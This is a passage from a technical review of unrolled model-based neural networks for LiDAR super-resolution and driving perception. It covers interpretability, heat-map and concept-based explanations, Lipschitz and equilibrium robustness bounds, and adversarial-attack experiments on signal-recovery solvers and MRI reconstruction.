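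A crash investigator would mostly use the intermediate estimates. Suppose a car hits a pedestrian who was standing 10 m away, and the recorded scan shows that the sensor measured the distance correctly. The investigator replays the scan and finds that in the second round the denoiser output 19 m, the distance of the wall behind the pedestrian. With $\beta = 0.5$, the data-consistency step then returned $(10 + 9.5)/1.5 = 13$ m. The investigator now knows which component shifted the estimate, but not why the denoiser output the wall's distance.

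None of this is much help to a passenger who wants to know why the car has just braked. The reason might be a pedestrian or a stopped lorry, but a super-resolution network only estimates distances.

### The case made by the surveys

Monga and colleagues argue that iterative algorithms are interpretable because people derived them from physics or knowledge of the field, and that an unrolled network inherits that knowledge. They also link interpretability to performance on new data, since a network with domain knowledge built in needs fewer parameters and is less likely to overfit. In the survey's three comparisons, the unrolled networks have between 1,800 and 78,000 parameters, and their conventional counterparts have between 8,300 and 12 million.

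Shlezinger, Whang and colleagues are more concerned with guarantees. When nobody understands how a network arrives at its predictions, it is hard to attach confidence intervals to them or guarantee a level of performance. They also warn that classical methods perform worse when their model of the world is inaccurate. An assumption that engineers can read can still be wrong, but they have a better chance of noticing the error.

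These arguments infer explainability from how people build the networks. One objection can be based on the survey by Monga and colleagues, which shows that unrolling also works in reverse. An ordinary multi-layer network can be read as an algorithm because it alternates linear and nonlinear operations, as many iterative algorithms do. Other researchers have interpreted residual networks as solvers of differential equations and convolutional networks as a form of sparse coding. The survey presents this as a way to understand conventional networks better. But if almost any network can be read as an unrolled algorithm, matching layers to iterations is not enough to make a network explainable. It matters more whether somebody chose the algorithm before training and whether the trained network still follows it.

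### Trained layers need not follow the algorithm

According to Shlezinger, Eldar and Boyd, the layers of an unrolled network gradually refine an estimate. Hadou, NaderiAlizadeh and Ribeiro (2023), in *Robust Stochastically-Descending Unrolled Networks*, tested whether LISTA, the original unrolled network, does this.

ISTA, the classical solver behind it, finds a sparse code $y$ for an image $x$ and a dictionary $D$ by repeating the update

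$$y_k = \mathcal{S}_{\alpha/\nu}\Big(y_{k-1} - \tfrac{1}{\nu} D^\top (D y_{k-1} - x)\Big)$$

The expression in brackets is a step of size $1/\nu$ towards a better match with the image. The function $\mathcal{S}$ then moves every number towards zero by $\alpha/\nu$ and sets any smaller number to zero, which keeps the code sparse. The corresponding LISTA layer, with learned $A_l$, $B_l$ and $\tau_l$, is

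$$y_l = \mathcal{S}_{\tau_l}\big(A_l x + B_l y_{l-1}\big)$$

In ISTA, $A$ would be $D^\top/\nu$ and $B$ would be $I - D^\top D/\nu$. Training sets the two matrices independently, so they no longer have to correspond to any dictionary or step size. The network that Hadou and colleagues tested had ten layers and mapped images of 1,024 pixels to codes of 1,228 numbers, so it had about 27.7 million learned parameters. Most of these have lost the meaning they had in ISTA, even though each layer still has the form of an ISTA step.

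The researchers trained the network on 32,000 small greyscale photographs, using the result of 10,000 ISTA iterations as the correct code for each. On test images the final output was practically correct, but the distance to the correct code and the value of the objective stayed nearly constant through the intermediate layers. Nearly all the improvement came in the last layer. The training loss scores only the final output, so it does not require the earlier layers' outputs to approach the correct code. Plotting those outputs to see an algorithm converge step by step would therefore reveal little.

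Hadou and colleagues' remedy is to impose descent constraints during training. For LISTA, they require of every layer that

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\|y_l - y^*\| - (1-\epsilon)\|y_{l-1} - y^*\|\big] \le 0$$

where $y^*$ is the correct code and $\epsilon$ is 0.05. In other words, each layer must bring the estimate at least 5% closer on average. Training gives each constraint a weight that rises for as long as the layer violates it. The constrained network matched the ordinary one in final accuracy, and its estimates now improved gradually. The requirement is modest, because ten layers that only just met it would still leave $0.95^{10}$, or 60%, of the starting distance, and the ordinary loss has to take care of the rest. But it does make a difference. When the researchers exempted only the first layer, that layer moved the estimate away from the answer.

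The constrained network also performed better on noisy images, an improvement that training on noise alone did not produce. The noise was random, so this result provides little evidence about how the network would perform under attack.

Each layer satisfies the constraint only on average over many inputs, and only with probability $1-\delta$. *Unrolled Neural Networks for Constrained Optimization* (2026) notes that the probability that all $K$ layers satisfy it can be as low as $(1-\delta)^K$, which is 35% for ten layers with $\delta = 0.1$. Its analysis therefore allows individual layers to break the constraint and shows that the estimates still approach a neighbourhood of the solution. An engineer can expect the estimates to improve overall but cannot assume that a particular layer improved the estimate for a particular scan.

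Ordinary unrolled networks did better in a second experiment by Hadou and colleagues, which used a five-layer network to fill in the missing centre of a photograph of a face. Even without constraints, the intermediate pictures improved gradually, but the part of the objective that measures how plausible a picture is went up and down from layer to layer. With constraints it fell steadily, although the pictures looked almost identical to those produced without them. Unrolled networks can thus produce useful intermediate estimates without special training, but a series of improving pictures doesn't prove that the network is minimising its stated objective.

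Designers of LiDAR networks could use the same kind of constraint, because they have the true dense scan during training. A crash investigator would not have the dense scan and could not compute the full objective, since the learned denoiser has replaced the formula for $\varphi$. But anyone with the recorded scan can still calculate the data term, $\|Y - SX\|^2$, after every round to see whether the estimate is moving towards or away from the sensor's readings.

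### The denoiser and the detector

Nearly all the weights in Xi and colleagues' network belong to the denoiser, and they are no easier to interpret than those of any other convolutional network. An engineer can know that the denoiser removes noise without knowing what else it might remove, such as a distant cyclist.

One answer is to unroll the denoiser as well. CDLNet, a network for removing noise from photographs, has layers like those of LISTA, built around a learned dictionary of small image patterns. An engineer can display each pattern as a picture. The thresholds are interpretable too, because they depend on the noise level. A threshold of 0.2 reduces a pattern's strength from 0.9 to 0.7 and removes a pattern with a strength of 0.1. This makes CDLNet easier to interpret than an unlabelled stack of filters. Still, an engineer who recognises each pattern as an edge or a texture may not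 be able to predict the combined effect of many patterns. CDLNet was also designed for photographs, which lack the sharp jumps in depth found in range images.

The other gap is that explaining the reconstruction does not explain the detector or segmentation network that processes the reconstructed scan. The vehicle acts on that network's output, and the network is usually purely data-driven. Xi and colleagues' object detector did worse on the data-driven network's scans than on less accurate interpolated ones. Even a complete account of the reconstruction would not have explained this result, because the cause lies partly in how the detector responds to the scans. The same gap exists for purifiers that their designers call explainable.

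Claiming to explain part of a perception system is much weaker than claiming that perception is explainable, but a partial explanation is still useful. If the reconstructed scan shows the pedestrian clearly and the detector reports nothing, an investigator can rule out the reconstruction step and concentrate on the detector.

### Heat maps and attacks on traffic signs

Post-hoc explanation leaves the detector's network unchanged and uses a separate method to explain its decisions afterwards, often with a heat map of the pixels that influenced them. Such maps might also expose attacks, since a network fooled by an attacker may rely on the wrong part of the image.

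*Evaluating the Effectiveness of Explainable AI for Adversarial Attack Detection* (2026) tested this idea on a German dataset of traffic-sign photographs in 43 classes. The classifier recognised 90.3% of unaltered signs. The study used NoiseCAM, which measures in two ways how much a network's internal features contribute to its answer. One calculation gives each feature a single weight for the whole image, and the other gives it a separate weight at every position. Subtracting the position weights from the overall weight should leave influence that the sign does not account for. The detector reduces the remainder to a score and raises an alarm if the score exceeds a threshold.

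The attacks were FGSM perturbations of four strengths. For comparison, the study tested a simpler heat map, which uses only the overall weights, and a detector based on the classifier's confidence in its answer. The table gives the range of results across the four strengths. AUC is the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen attacked image higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

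| Detector | AUC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| NoiseCAM | 0.52–0.53 | 51.8–52.9% |
| Simpler heat map | 0.50–0.55 | 49.3–49.4% |
| Classifier confidence | 0.78–0.83 | 57.1–67.1% |

The heat maps were barely better than guessing at detecting attacks. According to the study's text, the confidence detector was less accurate overall than the heat maps, but the study's own figures show the opposite. NoiseCAM caught 45.2% of attacked images at the lowest attack strength and only 32.3% at the highest, where the attacks nearly always succeeded. In the study's examples, the heat map of a misclassified sign still highlights the sign. It is a little fainter and more spread out than the map of an unaltered image, but otherwise similar. So the attack changed the classification without much changing which pixels mattered.

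Part of the poor accuracy comes from the threshold, which the study set at the median score of images with harmless random noise, so about half of such images will exceed it by design. But the AUC, which does not depend on the threshold, is just as discouraging.

This result comes from one heat-map method on one small classifier, with images of 32 by 32 pixels. According to the study, NoiseCAM had done better on high-resolution photographs, so a detector using a car's full camera image might give a different result. But the attacks targeted only the classifier. An adaptive attacker would also try to keep the heat map normal or the confidence high, so even the confidence detector's 0.83 is probably optimistic. The LiDAR super-resolution studies included no attacks, so they cannot show whether the intermediate estimates of an unrolled network would do any better.

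### Routing a driving decision through named concepts

The Concept-Wrapper Network (CW-Net) aims to give explanations in terms a driver would use. *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues, 2024) describes how a team from MIT and the self-driving company Motional built the network and installed it in a car. *Nature* published a later version of the paper on 2 September 2026.

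CW-Net works on the planner, not on perception. Motional's experimental planner generates 146 candidate trajectories. For each candidate $\tau_i$, a network $E$ combines the trajectory with a description of the scene $h$, and a final layer $R$ gives it a score according to how human-like it is. The car follows the candidate with the highest score. CW-Net replaces the final layer with two new ones:

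$$r_i = R\big(E(h, \tau_i)\big) \quad\longrightarrow\quad r'_i = R'\big(C(E(h, \tau_i))\big)$$

$C$ produces one number for each of eight or ten concepts, such as "approaching stopped vehicle" or "close to cyclist", and $R'$ calculates the score from those numbers alone. The team trained $C$ on labelled driving scenes, trained $R'$ to make the same choices as the original planner, and left the rest of the network unchanged. In simulation, driving performance changed by less than 1%.

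Kenny and colleagues call the explanations causally faithful because the score has to pass through the concepts. Tomov (2026), in *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car*, contrasts them with natural-language explanations that are easy to understand but may be inaccurate. The design guarantees that the decision depends on the concept numbers, but not that each number measures what its label describes. On held-out data, when $C$ signalled an approaching stopped vehicle, it was right about one time in five. The rate was 3% for pedestrians and rounds to zero for cyclists. Yet the new final layers agreed with the original planner's choice in 94% or 95% of cases, so the concept numbers evidently carry a good deal of information that their labels do not describe.

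Kenny and colleagues tested the system on a closed course and a private lot, with a safety driver at the wheel. They report three situations in which the system corrected the driver's understanding. In one, the car kept stopping beside a traffic cone. The driver blamed the cone, but the display showed "approaching stopped vehicle" shortly before each stop, although there was no vehicle. When the team removed the cone, the car still stopped in the same place.

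In another, the car stopped safely for a cyclist every time, while the cyclist concept stayed below 1%. The driver became more cautious and began to engage self-driving mode at lower speeds. MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes* reports that the display revealed that the planner was not properly configured for cyclists, but according to the 2024 paper, the display showed only a low number. A later analysis found that perception had detected the cyclist, that the planner had no input for cyclists, and that a rule-based backup had stopped the car. The low reading was still a useful warning. Kenny and colleagues argue that when $C$ cannot learn a concept, this is a sign that the planner does not represent it, as was the case here.

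In the remaining case, the car would not move off near parked vehicles. It was running a different version of CW-Net, in which the original planner drove the car and the concept classifier ran alongside it, so the explanation was post-hoc. The display still correctly suggested that the parked cars were the problem, so a helpful explanation did not require a faithful architecture.

The team then showed videos of the three events to 120 people online. Half saw the concept explanation, and the others were told only that the car had learned from human driving. Participants rated their agreement with the driver's mistaken first impression on a scale from 1 to 7. The average was 3.37 with the explanation and 5.46 without it. But the explanation contradicted the driver in all three cases and was right each time, so people who believed whatever the display showed would have produced the same result.

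A fourth event, which the team left out of the main results, illustrates this worry. The car braked for no visible reason and the stopped-vehicle concept activated, but the real cause was a fault in the component that generates the candidate trajectories. The explanation shifted participants' ratings significantly in this case too. The concept layer can only select among the candidates it receives, so its explanation cannot cover a fault that arises earlier. Unrolled preprocessing has the opposite problem, since it cannot account for faults that arise later.

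The *Nature* version includes different studies with people. According to The Rundown's *MIT's CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars*, one involved nine Motional experts and 30 other people. Another, with 99 participants, used recordings of a person driving the car on public roads to compare concept explanations with information about speed and steering. The concept explanations helped people predict what the car would do, including in surprising situations. Prediction is a better measure than agreement with a statement because participants' predictions can be wrong. Nobody has yet shown that the explanations prevent crashes, and according to the project's website, drivers needed time to interpret the percentages on the display.

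The planner takes the list of detected objects as given. If an attacker made a non-existent lorry appear in the LiDAR data, the display could show that the car was approaching a stopped vehicle, which would match the planner's input but not the road. An unrolled network works closer to the sensor, where such an attack enters, but there is less evidence that it helps anyone understand a failure. Hadou and colleagues measured distances and objective values, and the LiDAR studies measured accuracy and speed. A comparable test would give engineers a set of faulty reconstructions, show half of the engineers the intermediate estimates, and count how often each group identified the faulty component.

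## What theory says about sensitivity to adversarial inputs

An attacker can fool a classical algorithm that has learned nothing, although researchers usually discuss adversarial inputs as a weakness of learned networks. Sofer, Shaked and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Unveiling and Mitigating Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Iterative Optimizers* for the kind of iterative solver that designers unroll into networks. Building a network from such a solver therefore doesn't make the network immune to attack.

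### An attack that moves the minimum

Given a measurement $x$, a solver looks for the scene $s$ that minimises an objective $\mathcal{L}(x, s)$. If an attacker adds $\delta$ to the measurement, the solver finds

$$s^\star_{\text{adv}} = \arg\min_s \; \mathcal{L}(x + \delta, s)$$

The solver still works properly, but it minimises a slightly different objective, whose minimum may lie elsewhere. Extra iterations only bring the estimate closer to this wrong minimum. Monitoring the data term would not expose the attack, because the term still falls as the estimate moves towards the false readings. A harmful perturbation $\delta$ is often easy to find because the steps of many solvers are differentiable, so an attacker can pass gradients through them as through the layers of a network.

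How far the minimum moves is simplest to calculate for ordinary least squares, with no regulariser. Let $A$ be the matrix that turns a scene into measurements, with more measurements than unknowns and linearly independent columns. The minimiser of $\|x - As\|^2$ is $s^\star = (A^\top A)^{-1}A^\top x$. This formula is linear in $x$, so the attack shifts the answer by exactly

$$s^\star_{\text{adv}} - s^\star = (A^\top A)^{-1}A^\top \delta$$

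Among all perturbations of length at most $\epsilon$, the worst one causes a shift of

$$\big\|(A^\top A)^{-1}A^\top\big\|_2 \, \epsilon = \frac{\epsilon}{\sigma_{\min}(A)}$$

Here $\|\cdot\|_2$ of a matrix is its largest singular value, the most by which it can stretch a vector, and $\sigma_{\min}(A)$ is the smallest singular value of $A$. If that is 0.1, the solver amplifies the worst perturbation tenfold. (The inequality printed in the paper squares the left side but not the right. For $\epsilon = 0.01$ it would make the worst shift at least 0.32, while the closed form gives 0.1.)

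A small singular value corresponds to a quantity that the sensor barely registers. Suppose a sensor records one quantity at full strength and another at one-tenth strength. To recover the second, the solver has to multiply its reading by ten, which also multiplies anything an attacker added to that reading. Random noise of the same magnitude usually does less harm because little of it points in the sensitive direction.

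A regulariser can reduce the amplification, but it biases the estimate. Adding $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\|s\|^2$ to half the squared error changes the gain for a quantity with singular value $\sigma$ from $1/\sigma$ to $\sigma/(\sigma^2 + \lambda)$. With $\sigma = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 0.01$, the gain falls from 10 to 5, but the solver returns only half of the weak quantity's true value, even without an attack.

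In LiDAR super-resolution, by contrast, the matrix $S$ selects rows without weakening them, so its non-zero singular values are all 1. It leaves out the skipped pixels entirely, and how far an attack can move those depends on the regulariser or the learned denoiser.

### Following a perturbation from layer to layer

An unrolled network normally stops before it reaches a minimum, so the closed form no longer applies. Sofer and colleagues instead derive an upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant $C$, which limits how far the output can move:

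$$\|f(x + \delta) - f(x)\| \le C\,\|\delta\|$$

Their main example is proximal gradient descent, the family of solvers to which ISTA belongs. Each layer computes

$$s_{t+1} = \text{Prox}\big(M_t s_t + B_t x\big)$$

In the classical algorithm, $M_t = I - \mu A^\top A$ and $B_t = \mu A^\top$, where $\mu$ is the step size. Training can change both matrices. The $\text{Prox}$ step applies the regulariser, and in ISTA this step is the shrinking function $\mathcal{S}$.

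Now run the network twice, once on $x$ and once on $x + \delta$, and let $d_t$ be the distance between the two estimates after $t$ layers. Both runs start from the same guess, so $d_0 = 0$. In every layer, $M_t$ stretches the existing difference by at most $\|M_t\|_2$, the state gain. $B_t$ adds a new difference of at most $\|B_t\|_2\|\delta\|$, and $\|B_t\|_2$ is the input gain. With a convex regulariser, the proximal step cannot push two points further apart. ISTA with a threshold of 0.2, for instance, turns 0.9 and 0.1 into 0.7 and 0, which reduces their distance from 0.8 to 0.7. Hence

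$$d_{t+1} \le \|M_t\|_2\, d_t + \|B_t\|_2\,\|\delta\|$$

and repeating this for all $K$ layers gives

$$C = \sum_{t=0}^{K-1} \Big(\prod_{j=t+1}^{K-1} \|M_j\|_2\Big) \|B_t\|_2$$

The perturbation enters afresh at every layer, and the later layers shrink or enlarge what the earlier ones let in. (The formula in the paper has an extra factor $\mu_t$, although $B_t$ as defined there already contains the step size.)

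In a five-layer network with a state gain of 0.9 and an input gain of 0.1, the bound on the difference, per unit of perturbation, grows from 0.1 after the first layer to 0.41 after the fifth, so the network is certain to shrink any perturbation by more than half. If training triples the input gain to 0.3, the bound becomes 1.23, and the network may amplify an attack. The state gain matters more in deep networks. With a state gain of 1.1 and an input gain of 0.1, the bound is 0.61 after five layers and 5.7 after twenty.

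Ordinary training does not penalise large values of these gains, because its loss only measures accuracy on unaltered data. In simulations by Sofer and colleagues, it made unrolled ISTA more sensitive than the classical solver, whereas adversarial training lowered the bound. *Stability Bounds for the Unfolded Forward-Backward Algorithm* (Chouzenoux, Della Valle and Pesquet, 2024) had already analysed how altered measurements affect unrolled networks of this type ("forward-backward" is another name for proximal gradient).

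Even with a small $C$, an attacker who can change every pixel may be able to cause a large output change. A 16-row range image has 16,384 pixels. Shifting each range by 1 cm makes a perturbation of length $\sqrt{16{,}384} = 128$ cm, so even $C = 0.41$ permits an output change of length 52 cm. The bound allows that entire change to occur in a single pixel.

The bound can also be far too pessimistic. Consider a sensor with singular values of 1 and 0.1, a step size of 1 and no regulariser. The state gain is $1 - 0.1^2 = 0.99$ and the input gain is 1, so the bound approaches $1/(1 - 0.99) = 100$ as layers are added, whereas the closed form gives a true value of 10. The bound is loose because it combines the largest state gain with the largest input gain, but the component that persists most from layer to layer is the one that the sensor measures most weakly. With fewer measurements than unknowns,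 the classical state gain is at least 1, so the bound keeps growing with the number of layers whether or not the actual sensitivity does.

### Whether robustness carries over to new data

A network that has learned to withstand attacks on its training data may not withstand them on new data. Kouni (2025), in *Adversarial Generalization of Unfolding (Model-based) Networks*, gave the first theoretical bounds on this difference in robustness for unrolled networks.

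Compressed sensing recovers an image from far fewer measurements than it has pixels, which is possible if some transform of the image consists mostly of zeros. Kouni's network for this task, ADMM-DAD, unrolls a solver called the alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM) and learns the transform. The transform is an $N \times n$ matrix $W$, shared by all $K$ layers, that maps the $n$ pixels to a larger number $N$ of coefficients. The attack is a single-step, white-box version of FGSM that changes the measurements in the direction of the gradient by a total length of $\epsilon$.

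The bound concerns the gap between the average squared error on attacked training data and the expected squared error on attacked new data. With $J$ training examples, and leaving out other constants, it has the form

$$\text{gap} \lesssim \sqrt{\frac{N K \log(1 + \epsilon)}{J}}$$

The proof relies on a different Lipschitz constant from that of Sofer and colleagues. It measures how much the attacked output changes when the weights $W$ change and the attacker chooses a new perturbation in response. If the output changes slowly with $W$, a limited collection of networks can approximate every network that training could produce, and a small collection is less likely to fit the training data by chance. The constant grows exponentially with the number of layers, but the bound depends only on the logarithm of the collection's size, which leaves $K$ under the square root. The earlier bounds for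 general networks that Kouni compares grow in proportion to $\epsilon$ and with the product of the layers' norms.

The short formula is only a rough guide. At $\epsilon = 0$ it gives a gap of zero, while the full theorem still allows for the ordinary difference between training and new data. The theorem also assumes that outputs stay bounded and that the gradient the attacker uses never becomes too small.

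Kouni tested the theory on greyscale versions of CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, with a quarter as many measurements as pixels. Both training and testing included attacks. The measured gap grew with the number of layers and the attack size at roughly the predicted rate. It also did so under a ten-step PGD attack, which the theorem does not cover. Kouni also compared ADMM-DAD with ISTA-net, an unrolled network whose learned transform has only as many coefficients as there are pixels. The table shows the results for ten-layer networks on CIFAR-10.

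| Network | Attack size $\epsilon$ | Error, unaltered | Error, attacked | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADMM-DAD | 0.01 | 0.019 | 0.020 | 0.00002 |
| ADMM-DAD | 0.1 | 0.023 | 0.025 | 0.00004 |
| ADMM-DAD | 1 | 0.026 | 0.034 | 0.00012 |
| ISTA-net | 0.01 | 0.021 | 0.023 | 0.0070 |
| ISTA-net | 0.1 | 0.027 | 0.047 | 0.0055 |
| ISTA-net | 1 | 0.229 | 0.229 | 0.0015 |

ADMM-DAD does better than ISTA-net throughout. ISTA-net's results also show that a network can have a small gap between its errors on training and new data without being robust, because it may do equally badly on both. As the attack grows from 0.01 to 1, ISTA-net's error on attacked images rises tenfold while its gap shrinks.

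The bound also permits a larger gap as the number of coefficients $N$ increases, and the measured gap did grow. But the errors themselves fell on both unaltered and attacked images. Kouni therefore recommends a large $N$ for robustness, based on the experiments rather than the theorem.

The bound's numerical value is also of little use here. With 1,024 pixels, $N = 10{,}240$ and 50,000 training images, the theorem's leading factor, $\sqrt{Nn/J}$, is about 14 before any further constants. The measured gaps for ADMM-DAD, however, are around 0.0001 or less. The theory may describe the trend correctly, but it cannot certify this network. Kouni leaves open how tight the bounds are.

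### Stability of equilibrium models

Deep equilibrium models correspond to an unlimited number of identical layers. If each has a state gain $a$ below 1 and an input gain $b$, the shift $d$ of the equilibrium satisfies $d \le a d + b\|\delta\|$, and therefore

$$d \le \frac{b}{1 - a}\,\|\delta\|$$

For the gains used above, 0.9 and 0.1, the bound rises from 0.41 at five layers to 1 at equilibrium. Raising the input gain from 0.1 to 0.3 raises the equilibrium bound to 3. *Implicit Deep Learning* (El Ghaoui, Gu and colleagues, 2019) derives a bound of this form for a broad class of fixed-point networks. It measures the size of a perturbation by the largest change in any single input, which suits attacks that may alter every pixel slightly.

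A state gain below 1 also guarantees that exactly one equilibrium exists. Without such a condition, there may be none or several, even when the state is a single number. For example, the equation $s = \max(2s + x, 0)$ has no solution for $x = 1$ and two solutions, 0 and 1, for $x = -1$. Training alone does not reliably produce the condition. *Positive concave deep equilibrium models* (2024) tracked a standard upper bound on the gain and found that it was above 1 for most of the training with three common activation functions but stayed below 1 with a fourth.

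Monotone equilibrium networks, which Winston and Kolter introduced in *Monotone operator equilibrium networks* (2020), guarantee a unique equilibrium under a weaker condition. Their weight matrix $W$ has to satisfy

$$\langle (I - W)u, u\rangle \ge m\|u\|^2 \quad \text{for every } u$$

with a margin $m > 0$. For a single number $w$, this means $w \le 1 - m$. A weight of $-5$ is acceptable, although its gain of 5 breaks the earlier condition. *Quantization Robustness of Monotone Operator Equilibrium Networks* (2026) describes a way of constructing $W$ that builds in a chosen margin.

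The margin limits sensitivity too. If $U$ is the matrix that feeds the input into the layer, comparing the equilibrium equations for $x$ and $x + \delta$ gives $m d^2 \le \|U\|_2\|\delta\|\,d$, so

$$d \le \frac{\|U\|_2}{m}\,\|\delta\|$$

With a margin $m$ of 0.01 and an input gain of 1, a model is guaranteed a unique equilibrium but can still amplify a change in its input a hundredfold. *Lipschitz Bounded Equilibrium Networks* (2020) accordingly links a unique equilibrium to only a "certain level of robustness". A useful guarantee requires controlling the input gain, through $U$, as well as the margin. *Lipschitz Multiscale Deep Equilibrium Models* (2026) limits how strongly the model responds to its hidden state but does not account for the input. This is a sensible way to make the iterations converge, but it does not guarantee robustness against attack.

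In *Lyapunov-Stable Deep Equilibrium Models*, Chu, Wei and colleagues (2023) give a different kind of assurance, that the hidden state returns to the same equilibrium after a small disturbance. They treat the search for an equilibrium as a system moving through time. They also train a Lyapunov function, a kind of energy that is lowest at the equilibrium, and correct the system's motion wherever this energy would not fall fast enough.

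An adversarial input, however, changes the equation and can move the equilibrium itself. Consider the system

$$\frac{ds}{dt} = 10x - s$$

A system whose state $s$ returns to $10x$ from any starting point is globally stable, but changing the input $x$ by 0.1 moves its equilibrium by 1. Chu and colleagues argue that an attack fails if its effect on the hidden state stays within the stable neighbourhood, and they acknowledge that the outcome is unpredictable outside it. Their theorem does not specify how small a change to the pixels must be to keep the hidden state inside. They also note that the equilibria for different classes can lie so close together that the neighbourhoods offer little protection, so they add a layer to separate the equilibria. Their models withstood standard attacks better than plain equilibrium models on image benchmarks, but the stability theorem alone does not explain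 the size of the improvement.

Few of these guarantees concern model-based networks. The layers in Chu and colleagues' models are generic, as are those of monotone networks. Their equations come from the theory of optimisation and dynamical systems, but no part of them describes a sensor or a scene. *UTOPY* (2025) analyses a step that does include a sensor model, as in the image-reconstruction networks of Gilton, Ongie and Willett:

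$$s \;\mapsto\; D\big(s - \tau \nabla g(s)\big)$$

The function $g$ measures disagreement with the sensor, $\tau$ is a step size, and $D$ is a learned network that acts as the denoiser. A unique fixed point exists if $D$ has a Lipschitz constant $\ell$ below 1 and $\tau < (1 - \ell)/(\ell G)$, where $G$ is the Lipschitz constant of $\nabla g$. With $\ell = 0.9$ and $G = 1$, this condition requires a step size below about 0.11.

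### From a recovered signal to a labelled scene

Most of this theory concerns recovering a signal, whereas a vehicle acts on labels. If a purifier has Lipschitz constant $C$ and the perception network behind it has $C_f$, the system's constant is at most $C \times C_f$. This limits how far each class's score can move. The label changes when one score overtakes another, so it is guaranteed not to change only if the winning class leads by more than twice that distance. With $C = 0.41$, $C_f = 50$ and a perturbation of length 0.1, each score can move by up to 2.05, so the winner needs a lead of more than 4.1. Because pessimistic bounds on the two networks multiply, the required lead may be far larger than necessary. Better calculations can reduce it. *Semialgebraic Representation of Monotone Deep Equilibrium Models and Applications to Certification* (2021) computes consistently tighter bounds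 for monotone networks than an earlier method, whose bound for attacks on every pixel it calls "rather crude".

The learned denoiser is a harder problem. The layer-by-layer derivation relied on a proximal step that cannot push two estimates apart, and a trained denoiser comes with no such promise. In the simple LiDAR network, the data-consistency step passes the denoiser's output through unchanged for skipped pixels, so the state gain can be as large as the denoiser's Lipschitz constant $\ell$. The input gain is $1/(1 + \beta)$. If the network starts from a fixed guess and runs for $K$ rounds, the bound is

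$$C = \frac{1}{1 + \beta}\sum_{j=0}^{K-1} \ell^{\,j}$$

With $\beta = 0.5$ and six rounds, this comes to 3.1 for $\ell = 0.9$, 4 for $\ell = 1$ and 42 for $\ell = 2$.

Keeping $\ell$ small limits how well a denoiser can remove noise. A denoiser that leaves clean scans unchanged cannot have $\ell$ below 1, because the distance between two different clean scans must stay the same. Removing stray points at the edges of objects requires a much larger $\ell$. Suppose a pedestrian stands at 10 m in front of a wall at 19 m, and the denoiser assigns each doubtful pixel to whichever is nearer. A pixel at 14.4 m becomes 10 m and one at 14.6 m becomes 19 m, so changing the input by 20 cm changes the output by 9 m, and $\ell$ is at least 45. If a designer caps $\ell$ at 1, the output can go from 10 m to 19 m only when the input changes by at least 9 m, so some of the stray points between the pedestrian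 and the wall must remain.

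## Controlled experiments outside driving

The actual effect of an attack may be much smaller than a Lipschitz bound allows. To measure it, researchers need tasks where they know the right answer and can change one thing at a time. Many such experiments come from signal recovery, medical imaging and the classification of small photographs. They matter for vehicles mainly because they can help separate two possible sources of robustness, a network's structure and its training.

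### Sparse signals and two solvers

Sofer and colleagues tested their theory on simulated signals for which the mathematical model is exactly right. Each signal $s$ has 1,500 entries, of which only 5 are non-zero. A random matrix $H$ converts it into 256 measurements $x$, with a little noise on top. The solver looks for the signal that minimises

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\|x - Hs\|^2 + 0.01\,\|s\|_1$$

where $\|s\|_1$, the sum of the absolute values, favours signals with few non-zero entries. The attacker may shift every measurement by up to $\epsilon$, and the researchers tried values from 0.005 to 0.085. A typical measurement has a magnitude of about 1.1, so even the largest attack changes it by only 8% or so.

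They first attacked two classical solvers, ISTA and ADMM, with a close relative of PGD and a variant that adds momentum. Averaged over 1,200 trials, both attacks changed both solvers' solutions. In one example with $\epsilon = 0.025$, the attacked measurements look almost identical to the originals, yet ISTA converges more slowly and to a substantially different signal. ISTA and ADMM minimise the same objective but differed in sensitivity, because the attacker computes the perturbation through a particular solver.

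The weakness also appears outside sparse signals. Sofer and colleagues attacked a solver that splits 11 photographs of one person into an expressionless face and the changing expressions. Barely visible changes to the photographs blurred the mouths and eyes in the output. In a third test, on a solver that steers radio beams, ordinary jamming would have needed over 50% more noise power to do as much harm as one of the attacks.

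The researchers then unrolled ISTA into a five-layer LISTA network and trained it once on ordinary measurements and once on attacked ones. With ordinary training, LISTA was more sensitive than ISTA, but the adversarially trained version was the most robust of the three. The same pattern appeared with the momentum attack and the Carlini-Wagner attack, which has no fixed size limit and instead balances the size of the perturbation against the damage it does.

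With ADMM, by contrast, ordinary training made a six-layer unrolled version less sensitive than the classical solver, and adversarial training reduced its sensitivity further.

Adversarial training reduced accuracy on clean measurements only slightly. LISTA networks trained against small attacks were about as accurate as ISTA on these measurements, and sometimes more accurate. Training against larger attacks reduced accuracy by about a tenth of the distortion that attacks caused. The adversarially trained ADMM network was the least accurate of the three ADMM versions on clean data.

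The comparison between LISTA and ISTA mixes the effects of learning and depth, because ISTA ran until it converged and LISTA stopped after five layers. Comparing the two LISTA networks is cleaner, since they have the same layers and differ only in their training. Changing the training moved LISTA from the most sensitive solver to the least sensitive, while unrolling with ordinary training improved one solver's robustness and reduced the other's. In these simulations, training affected robustness more consistently than structure did.

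However, the simulations don't include a purely data-driven network, so they can't show whether one would have done as well with the same training. In the momentum and Carlini-Wagner tests, the researchers also trained on the kind of attack they tested with, which is the easiest case for adversarial training.

### The dispute over reconstructed images

Researchers in medical imaging have argued for years about how reliably neural networks reconstruct images. An MRI scanner measures the spatial frequencies of an image, and skipping some of them shortens the scan. Software then fills in the missing frequencies, much as LiDAR super-resolution fills in missing rows. In 2020, Antun and colleagues reported that almost undetectable changes to the input could cause severe artefacts in images reconstructed by neural networks.

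In *Solving Inverse Problems With Deep Neural Networks*, Genzel, Macdonald and März (2020) objected that Antun and colleagues had computed attacks only for the learned methods, so nobody could tell whether the networks were more fragile than classical methods. They also wanted measured errors instead of a visual comparison, and suspected that the networks had been unstable because they were trained without noise.

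Genzel and colleagues therefore trained more than 25 networks themselves. For each image, they searched for the perturbation of limited size that maximised the reconstruction error.

They ran the same attack on total-variation minimisation, a classical method that favours images made of flat regions and has a proof of robustness. The attack required gradients through the solver, so they unrolled ADMM with fewer iterations and a good starting point. If that shortcut weakened the attack, their figures overstate the robustness of total variation.

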